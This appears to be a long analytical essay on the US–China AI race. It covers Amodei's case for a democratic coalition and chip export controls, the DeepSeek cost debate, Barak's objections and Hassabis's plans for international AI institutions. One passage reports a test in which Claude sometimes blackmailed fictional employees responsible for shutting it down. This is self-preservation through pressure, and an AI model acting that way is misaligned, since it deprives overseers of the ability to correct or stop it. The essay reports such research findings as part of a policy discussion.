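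But if China races anyway, the world may lose control of AI even without the United States racing, and by staying out the United States gives up its chance of being the country that keeps control. It should then race unless p is close to zero or its own racing would make an accident much more likely. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest if control is hopeless. If control is only difficult, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so trust, or some way of checking, matters after all.

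Amodei thinks controlling AI is difficult but possible. In 2026 he accepted that there was a real risk of AI turning on people, but rejected the claims that this was inevitable or that theory alone made it probable. Anthropic's own tests had given him evidence of the risk, including an experiment in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in charge of shutting it down. Models from the other major developers often did the same. He also thought that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way of enforcing an agreement with them.

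The usual answer to Tegmark is that a safe lead leaves time for caution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that an allied project with a clear lead would feel less pressure to race and could test its systems properly. Amodei made the same case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying autocracies the chips to build powerful AI would give democracies a "buffer" they could "spend" on building it more carefully, while still comfortably winning. He did not think the buffer could last more than a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips.

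This is a good answer, but the coalition cannot use the same months for both military advantage and caution. If it were two years ahead and needed 18 months to turn its lead into military superiority, it would have only six months left for caution. Amodei admitted that taking time over safety was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. A few years might also be too short to learn how to control such systems, in which case the lead would only determine which country had the accident.

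Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also race one another inside the coalition, and a lead over China does not slow them down. Amodei wanted a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation to manage this competition. But he conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and judicious regulation, and in a later essay he described the policy apparatus as "slow and rickety". Without common rules, the companies would probably use the time gained from a lead over China to try to beat each other.

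### Limits on the democracies

The buffer was one of two important changes to the plan in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that came out on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The other was that Amodei now treated democracies as a danger too. He still wanted a coalition of democracies to dominate powerful AI, but he put much stricter conditions on what its members could do. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements, which is true of its aim but not of these conditions.

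Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China was second only to the United States in AI and already had a high-tech surveillance state, which it had used against the Uyghurs. Democracies that were competitive in AI came second. Undemocratic countries with large data centers came third, because they might seize the data centers and use the AI running on them. He did not name any, though the description would fit the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE. AI companies came last. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include them but said they might, for example, use their products to brainwash millions of customers.

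Amodei worried that AI could let democratic governments act without people's cooperation. A government that wants to turn its army on its own citizens needs soldiers who will obey, and some may refuse. A swarm of armed drones might need only a handful of operators. Laws and norms usually keep the military and intelligence services from being used against citizens, but a few people with powerful AI might get around them. Amodei thought some democracies were already letting these safeguards erode. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack the body itself.

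Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regarded domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He argued that existing law might not be enough to prevent them, because it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation people had in public. In the past nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but an AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal. He supported new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

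Amodei was less strict about fully autonomous weapons and about using AI to plan strategy, because democracies might need both to defend themselves. His main fear about these uses was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He wanted safeguards before anyone rushed to use such weapons, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee them. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons soon led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

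According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei considered the same tools legitimate when democracies used them against autocracies. That is roughly right about intelligence operations and getting information past censors. But he also wrote that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as crimes against humanity, and he did not exempt democracies. He wanted democracies to restrain themselves first to set a precedent for an international taboo.

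These limits are meant to address a weakness in Amodei's case, its assumption that the coalition will stay democratic. They would help if legislatures passed them and courts enforced them. As a principle, though, the ban on resembling autocracies leaves a lot to the judgment of the government that wants the new tool, and governments seldom think they resemble autocracies. Amodei also did not explain what the coalition would do if a member broke these limits. By then that member might have the best AI in the world, particularly if it was the United States.

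The plan assumes that AI will obey its owners, and the buffer is meant to give researchers more time to learn how to control it. The buffer also makes the plan depend more on the size of the lead, which must now be large enough to allow for safety work as well as military superiority. To protect the lead, Amodei relied on export controls and on democracies reaching recursive self-improvement before any authoritarian country did.

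Amodei did nothing to make a first strike less likely and may have made one more likely. He wrote that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies as well as defend itself against them. He also considered the stronger view that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese leadership could easily read these statements as a threat to its survival. He also doubted that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with powerful AI.

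Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of a "childlike, Manichean view of the world" in which democracies battle autocracies. That is unfair to the essay, which puts democracies second on its list of dangers. The magazine is more convincing when it says his reasoning leads to an arms race, because despite his warnings he still concluded that democracies had to match and outclass autocracies militarily.

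### Decentralization by centralized means

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who works on AI safety, published a different objection in a post titled *All Watched Over*. The title comes from the same Richard Brautigan poem as that of Amodei's 2024 essay. The post does not mention the entente strategy. Barak wrote it after a discussion with Altman but said that the views were his own and that he agreed with many parts of both of Amodei's essays.

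Barak recalled that the Californian hobbyists who liked Brautigan's poem in the 1970s wanted small, cheap computers that would take power away from the owners of large ones. AI has been moving the other way, because companies improve it by using more computing power in ever larger data centers. He asked who would rule Amodei's "country of geniuses", the company that owned the data center or the AI itself. He was also uneasy about Amodei's suggestion that, in one possible future economy, AI systems might decide how to distribute resources to people. He thought this looked rather like a benevolent dictatorship.

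He accepted that the dangers were real but worried that they encouraged people to think the "good guys must win" and that the end justified the means. He wrote that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He thought no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He pointed to violent revolutions, which often end in dictatorship, and doubted that people could reach a decentralized future "via centralized means".

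Amodei's plan concentrates power at almost every step, though he could reply that his coalition would have many members and that he wants checks on all of them. A few companies would build the AI, and a few governments would control the chips and have military superiority over everyone else. They would be expected to share the benefits and respect the limits once nobody could force them to. Amodei hoped laws would bind them, but he wanted the coalition to take the lead as soon as possible, and most of those laws had not been written.

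Barak's own position is weaker on China and on terrorism. If one country can get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, spreading AI widely among the citizens of other countries would not protect them. And Amodei feared that giving everyone a genius in their pocket would help some people make biological weapons. Barak replied that people should invest in safeguards and be empirical about both the risks and the safeguards' effectiveness. That is sensible advice for risks that emerge gradually, but if one country were pulling irreversibly ahead, there might not be much time to gather evidence.

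## Dario Amodei's case for keeping advanced chips from China

The entente strategy had mentioned blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips only in passing. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei argued for keeping advanced chips from China in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger. Pottinger had served in Trump's first administration and now chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration that it had a chance to give the free world a historic advantage. They thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2027 and be able to finish work that takes people months or years, such as designing weapons.

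American rules already banned direct sales of the best chips to China, but China used shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import the chips, a loophole that worried Amodei and Pottinger. They wanted Washington to supply data centers in such countries only if the operators met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware and keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners.

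Skeptics said that countries facing such terms would buy Chinese chips instead, and Altman later expressed similar doubts about the controls. Amodei and Pottinger answered in their op-ed that Huawei's Ascend chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that China seemed unable to make enough even for itself, since no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. They also cited the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, who had said that restrictions on those machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. They thought the next four years would matter most, because gains in AI were likely to compound.

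### Three reasons costs change

Two weeks after the op-ed, DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's shares soon fell by about 17 percent. R1 raised doubts about the purpose of export controls because it suggested that a Chinese company could nearly match American models for $6 million. At the end of January, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important. His argument starts with three facts about how companies train AI.

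The first is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders helped document while working at OpenAI. If a company spends more on training, the model gets steadily better at a wide range of tasks. As an illustration, Amodei supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He thought another tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

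Second, new research ideas and better hardware keep making it possible to get the same result for less money. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds small improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of 2x, and very occasionally finds one of 10x. He guessed that these improvements together were cutting the cost of a model of a given quality by about 4x a year.

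Finally, companies sometimes find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on ever more internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices reasoning through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Spending on this stage was so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. So for a short time, several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply if they started from a strong model. Amodei expected this period to end as everyone spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on the second stage.

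### What DeepSeek should have paid

R1 was such a reasoning model. DeepSeek had built it on V3, released about a month before Amodei wrote, and he considered V3 the real innovation. DeepSeek's engineers had improved, among other things, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at about $6 million, and Amodei accepted the figure for the sake of argument. But he denied that American companies had spent billions to do the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he thought was still better, had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier.

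Amodei then estimated what a model like DeepSeek-V3 should have cost to train. With costs falling 4x a year, a company should be able to match a year-old American model for a quarter of the price. V3 was also about 2x behind the American models on the scaling curve, meaning it performed like a model trained with half as much computing power, which halves the expected cost again. A cost about 8x lower than that of the year-old American models would therefore have been normal.

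Amodei did not reveal exactly what Sonnet had cost. If it was $40 million, the trend implies a cost of $5 million for V3, slightly less than DeepSeek spent. But this result depends heavily on his guess that costs fall 4x a year. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by 1.68x a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about $12 million, twice what DeepSeek spent. The 4x figure is plausible, because Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months after GPT-4's release, at about a tenth of the price to users. However, user prices don't directly measure training costs, and Amodei was assessing a competitor.

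The $6 million also covered only the training of one model. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which it could use for experiments and for models it had not released. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had two or three times as many. But he thought it was new and geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in costs.

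### From cheaper models to two worlds

Amodei thought AI companies would put all the savings from efficiency gains into smarter models rather than spend less, because smarter models were worth so much more. In an early 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that spending on models was rising by something like 10x a year even as the cost of a given level of intelligence fell by 4x.

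Efficiency gains also do not close a gap in chips. Suppose the United States has ten times as many chips as China and a new method makes every chip four times as productive. Once both countries have the method, the United States still has ten times the effective computing power, and its best model is much more capable than before. This is why Amodei told the council that cheaper training made it more important to keep a billion-dollar model from an adversary.

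Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have powerful AI, in what he called a "bipolar" world. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and the world would be "unipolar". Amodei wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, so they would be the most important factor in deciding between the two outcomes.

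China could end up with somewhere between tens of thousands of chips and millions, though. With 500,000, it would fit neither description very well, and this might be the most likely result if the controls partly worked.

### What smugglers can hide

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips did not prove the export controls had failed, as many people thought, because nobody had designed the controls to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He said smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips might also be hard to move physically.

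He argued that DeepSeek's reported mix of chips showed the controls were adapting. The H100, Nvidia's standard chip for American customers, had never been legal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek had were smuggled. In an interview that February with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he put the number at about 10,000, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia had made the H800, which had slower connections between chips. Engineers found ways around this limit, and Washington banned the H800 in October 2023, probably after DeepSeek had received its supply. The H20 was still legal. It was poor for training models but good for running them, and Amodei wanted to ban it because reasoning models do much of their computation while running.

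His point about size holds for any single buyer, but a million chips could arrive in separate shipments, and twenty companies that each hid as many as DeepSeek owned would together have a million. The op-ed had already described the easier method of leaving the chips in another country and using them there. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked about Chinese companies that rent American chips from cloud providers, Amodei was less concerned, because the provider can cut off access at once. He conceded that the customer would still keep any model it had trained, and that such rentals would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale. In June 2026, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that smuggling and loopholes had apparently let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China.

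### Fifty thousand chips or a million

*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by calling the threat from DeepSeek exaggerated while wanting to stop it, and by saying the export controls were working although DeepSeek had smuggled chips. His position is less contradictory than this suggests, because he was fairly relaxed about the model DeepSeek had made with 50,000 chips but worried about what it could make with millions.

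In Amodei's illustration of the scaling laws, ten times the computing power adds 20 points on coding tasks. At that rate, an American company with two or three times DeepSeek's chips would lead by only about 6 to 10 points. With so small a lead, a Chinese model close to the frontier is to be expected, so V3 is not evidence against the claim that chips are decisive. A company with a million chips would have twenty times as many as DeepSeek, worth about 26 points, which is rather more than the step from undergraduate to PhD. Only a gap of that size would really test the claim, and Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers.

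The same figures also weaken Amodei's case, because they imply that the controls would delay a Chinese model of a given level by only a few years. If that level takes a million chips one year and the number needed falls by 4x a year, it takes 250,000 the next year and 62,500 the year after, which is not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had already. Part of the 4x comes from newer chips that the controls would withhold, so China would probably wait somewhat longer. The controls might do more to limit how many copies China could run, since every copy needs chips, and Amodei's idea of powerful AI includes millions of copies.

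Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from 2026, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though Washington had been tightening controls. This seems to weaken Amodei's case, but it doesn't show how far China would have got with unlimited chips. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that he thought the race would then have been much tighter. That is a fair reply, but it is risky to rely on because defenders of the controls could give it whatever the gap was. Statements from Chinese companies are better evidence. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

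### Why parity might favor China

Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. He wrote that even if the United States and China had equal AI, China had a large industrial base and could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. He gave no evidence for the second claim. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* pointed out that OpenAI was already working with Anduril, an American weapons company, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft competed for military contracts. The United States was therefore already making a substantial effort, though China's might still be greater.

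The industrial argument is better. If both countries' AI can design an equally good drone, the country that can build more of them, probably China, has the advantage. But China would still have its factories in a unipolar world. Denying it chips would not by itself increase American drone production, so American AI would have to be good enough to make up for China's manufacturing advantage.

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei's main reason this time was different: it might be unclear whose AI would win a fight. He argued that nuclear deterrence is stable because both sides know what a war would do to them. If two countries each believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning, they cannot both be right, but they are much more likely to fight.

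Suppose two rivals could divide something equally or fight for all of it, with each losing the equivalent of 30 percent of its value in the fighting. If both think the odds are even, fighting is worth 50 minus 30, or 20 percent, and each would rather have its half. If both are 90 percent confident of winning, fighting seems to be worth 60 percent, and both prefer it. This argument, unlike the one in the 2025 essay, does not require China to be the more militaristic country. But war is likely here because of uncertainty about who would win, and an American lead of unknown size would also leave Beijing uncertain.

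### How long the lead would last

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei said only that recursive self-improvement might make a temporary lead durable. Without it, by his own account, the lead would not last long. He told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible, although he accepted that China might need 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips. Theft could also erode the lead, as could falling training costs. He said that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be much harder.

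Amodei already had in mind the safety buffer he described in 2026, and suggested using six months of a two-year lead for it. The United States could also stay ahead by speeding up, but that would leave less time for care. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the AI industry used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Amodei agreed with opponents of regulation that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, but he wanted export controls partly so that the country could adopt some regulation without falling behind.

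Amodei acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls also have a long-term drawback, since they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. He told ChinaTalk that 10 to 15 years was "like an eternity" because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, though at the council he called the next ten years critical. If AI improves itself quickly and the first few years settle who is dominant, a much stronger Huawei in 2035 would matter little. If progress is more gradual, the United States may have given up its hold on the Chinese chip market for a lead of two years or less.

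Some critics thought Amodei could hope for delay at most. A Chinese AI engineer argued in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that export controls might change the pace of AI development but could not give the United States a monopoly or shut China out. Amodei could accept nearly all of this. By 2026 he was telling Patel that "the other side is always catching up" and that he did not want the leader to take complete control. He wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiated the rules for powerful AI.

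That aim is more modest and easier to defend, because a lead would need to exist only at the right moment. But China would have good reason to delay the negotiations if it expected to catch up in two years. Amodei made a much bolder claim in 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He had earlier told ChinaTalk that a three-year lead was impossible.

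### Sharing the benefits without the chips

In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China or any other authoritarian country the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He wrote that the goal "is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." On its face, this goal does not require a unipolar world, because two equally strong countries would each prevent the other from dominating. His argument therefore depends on his claim that China would pull ahead if the two countries were at parity, one of the less certain parts of his case.

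ChinaTalk's host asked how keeping advanced chips from China fitted with Amodei's hopes in "Machines of Loving Grace", when one-sixth of humanity lives there. Amodei answered that companies could keep the model on their own computers and rent out access. He said Chinese customers could use it to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while the company would block anyone who asked how to build a hydrogen bomb or find nuclear submarines.

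Some requests are obviously civilian or obviously military, but a lot of engineering is neither. Better batteries, for example, go into both cars and drones. Anthropic did not try to separate the two. Its terms already barred use of Claude in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. RTÉ reported that the ban covered any company more than 50 percent owned by companies in unsupported regions, because Anthropic feared that these customers would build applications that would eventually serve military and intelligence services. Even a Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore would lose access. OpenAI did not offer its products in China either.

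Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but if so, renting out the model is not yet a way to share its benefits with China. In 2026 Amodei suggested to Patel that companies could sell the cures to authoritarian countries but not the chips or the data centers. This is much easier to reconcile with export controls, since drugs cannot be used to design missiles. It would also leave China buying its medicine from an industry it was not allowed to build. Patel objected that both countries would be richer if they traded freely. Amodei replied that powerful AI would make growth easy, but that political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would be hard to achieve.

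## Demis Hassabis's case for international scientific cooperation

Altman and Amodei wanted democracies to reach AGI first. Hassabis talked much more about how AGI should be developed than about who should develop it, and he wanted countries to cooperate on the final stages.

Hassabis supported international scientific cooperation before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue in terms of national power. In 2023, he said the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He wanted an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Later, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he said he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for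 the final few years before AGI, according to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*.

According to Tech Now's *Google Warns AI May Reach Human-Level Intelligence by 2030, Raising Existential Risks*, Hassabis called in February 2025 for a research center like CERN, an agency like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a UN-style body to oversee the development and use of AGI. Tech Now is a minor website, but two other outlets reported parts of the plan that spring. NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* mentioned the UN-style body, and DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) mentioned the research center and the monitoring agency.

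Hassabis wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to cooperate but had no specific plan for getting them to do so, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, an interview from the Paris AI summit that February. The institutions he chose as models give some idea of what that cooperation would involve.

### A CERN for AGI

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, partly because none of them could easily pay for large particle accelerators alone. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

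An AGI center would need far more money than CERN. Amodei thought the first powerful AI would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, more than CERN spends in ten years. Governments could buy the chips, or companies could lend theirs. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) points out that only a few technology giants have computing power on that scale. They could take back any chips they lent, so the center would depend on the companies whose race it was supposed to end. Hassabis runs only a division of Google, so he could not promise Google's share.

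Countries might find it harder to share the model's weights than its cost. CERN can publish nearly everything because its findings, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, can't be used to do much harm. Hassabis told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent" of open science, but he also asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose technology for harm. Given that risk, the center could publish its safety research but not its weights. Staff from dozens of countries would have to work on a model that none of them could take home. Their conditions would be less like CERN's than those at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs.

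The center could instead give members access over a network, as Amodei suggested for Chinese customers, but the members would have to trust the host country not to cut them off. They would also depend on the United States, whose export controls could stop the center from getting chips.

CERN's research is also easier for countries to share, because discoveries in particle physics rarely have commercial or military value. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

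Other people use the same name for something less ambitious. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the idea of an international AI research coalition inspired by CERN has gained prominence among academics and policymakers. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes a European project to build trustworthy AI and revive Europe's technology industry. Europe could start such a project without American or Chinese agreement. But the existing labs would keep competing, whereas Hassabis wanted their best researchers to finish the work together.

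### Inspectors and a technical UN

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium they find, and they install seals and cameras. An AI agency could begin by tracking chips and electricity, as OpenAI suggested in 2023. But the same chips can run a shopping assistant or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing. They would have to see the labs' trade secrets, and military secrets if a lab worked for the armed forces. A model's weights are also easier to steal unnoticed than uranium, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

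Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which open only the facilities they choose. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the same five countries can veto any action there. Under similar rules for AI, the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, could refuse inspection. To inspect labs in both San Francisco and Hangzhou, an agency would need powers that the IAEA has never had.

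The UN-style body would have the most political job. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that the world needed international standards for how people build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they use them. Experts could settle some of this, such as how to test whether a model helps people make toxins. But the American and Chinese governments would presumably disagree about what goals an AGI should have, however technical the body was, and the UN has not solved the problem of such disagreements. Each country has one vote in its General Assembly, but few of the Assembly's resolutions are binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them.

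### Why national rules would not be enough

At the South by Southwest festival in London on 2 June 2025, Hassabis said that the most important thing was international cooperation, "because the technology is across all borders", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*. He added that every country would use AI, and that many did research or hosted data centers. He had made the same point at a TIME summit in April, saying that regulation was not much use if it applied in "only one small part of the world" (TIME, 2025).

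Hassabis told Axios that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them. This is more true of using AI than of building it. A criminal can download an open-weight model in a country with no rules, but only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train a model near the frontier. In 2023, Altman thought an international agency was workable for roughly that reason. The American and Chinese governments could do a lot to regulate training without waiting for other countries, so the task may be easier than Hassabis made it sound.

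He also thought a race gets in the way of careful research. Perrigo asked him how likely AI systems were to deceive people and escape their control. Hassabis answered that nobody knew, since winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were on both sides of the question. Control might prove easier than the pessimists feared, but he wanted researchers to measure the risk in advance. A company that expects its competitor to release first has little reason to wait for those measurements. Amodei wanted a lead long enough to allow for caution, while a joint project would remove the competition that made a lead necessary.

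But a joint project could still make a mistake that nobody else could catch. CERN partly addresses this problem by having separate teams run two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS. In 2012 both teams found the Higgs boson, each confirming the other's result. An AGI center could similarly have rival teams test each other's models. Limiting the power of whoever ran the center would be harder, and Barak's objection to a monopoly on intelligence applies to the center as much as to Amodei's coalition. Hassabis wanted to involve philosophers, economists and social scientists, but they could only advise unless they had a vote.

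Institutions like these take years to build. Physicists proposed a European laboratory in 1949, and CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In April 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away, which would leave barely enough time to build another CERN. There would not be enough time if AGI arrived before the end of Trump's term, as Altman expected, or in 2026, as Amodei thought possible.

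Hassabis also had a stricter threshold for AGI than Altman or Amodei. His test was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. He told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition for various reasons, including to raise money. The three companies would therefore find it hard to agree on when the last steps toward AGI had begun.

Hassabis admitted that governments were a long way from cooperating. In London he said it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". In Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, he pointed to climate change as a bad sign. In April he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on the climate soon enough to make a meaningful difference and was counting on new technology, including AI, instead. It is odd to give up on collective action over the climate and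 then depend on it for AGI. AI may be the easier case, since it involves far fewer companies and governments than carbon emissions do, but that is hard to reconcile with his view that most nations have to agree.

### "Democracies should lead"

On 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris interview, Hassabis took a position much closer to Altman's in *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog. He wrote it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). They described a "global competition" for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

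Google also dropped its 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The promise had covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The post announced new principles without mentioning either subject. In place of the fixed rule, Google promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge for itself whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), the new principles still guided its work a year later.

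When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained its promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. By 2025, Perrigo writes, Google was selling services that included this AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Asked whether he had compromised to build AGI, Hassabis said no.

Hassabis gave his reasons for Google's shift in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said AI models were now so widely available that much of the technology had become a commodity. He also thought democratic values were under threat, and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially capable, for example in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks that used AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building them.

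If armies can download good models for free, Google's refusal to supply them does less to keep AI out of war than it did in 2018. But that does not show that Google should supply them, and the point applies least to the specialized work Hassabis most wanted to do. The defense argument is even weaker, because Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, which it could do without dropping its ban on weapons. Hassabis told Axios that Google's values and intent had not changed, which may be true even though its commitments had changed.

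The post is compatible with Hassabis's call for international safety standards, but it conflicts with his plan for a shared AGI center if China takes part. Democracies can lead in AI and still agree on standards with China, much as Altman wanted to compete and keep talking. Hassabis mostly spoke of standards when he discussed what governments should do next. But if Chinese scientists join a shared center for the last steps to AGI, democracies will lose their lead where it matters most. He could preserve that lead by excluding China, as Western Europe excluded the Soviet Union when it built CERN. The Soviet bloc then set up its own laboratory at Dubna in 1956, and if China set up a second AGI center, the race would continue.

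Military work also makes inspection harder. The IAEA's strictest inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. A government that buys military AI from the labs building AGI has a good reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

### A pause if everyone agreed

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in building larger models, if every other major company was willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he said, and he again described his dream of an international CERN for the final steps. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this was easy to say because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the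 world agreed at least on minimum standards.

Wright is right that Hassabis gave up nothing by giving this answer, but it could still be useful if others gave it too. If every lab were willing to stop provided that the rest did, they would need only a way to check that everyone had stopped, since they would no longer have to persuade one another that stopping was a good idea. Hassabis didn't offer a way to check at Davos, but he and Amodei both stressed cooperation on safety standards in a joint session there, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. He now put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 percent, which left less time to build the institutions he wanted.

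In April, Hassabis still described international coordination on safety as "very hard with geopolitics as it is today" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). At the G7, he joined Amodei in calling for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

### An American first step

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for the most advanced models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. In June the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, which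 Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call".

This time Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private organization that polices American stockbrokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wanted the AI version to also get most of its money from industry and work under federal oversight, with independent experts holding a majority on its board.

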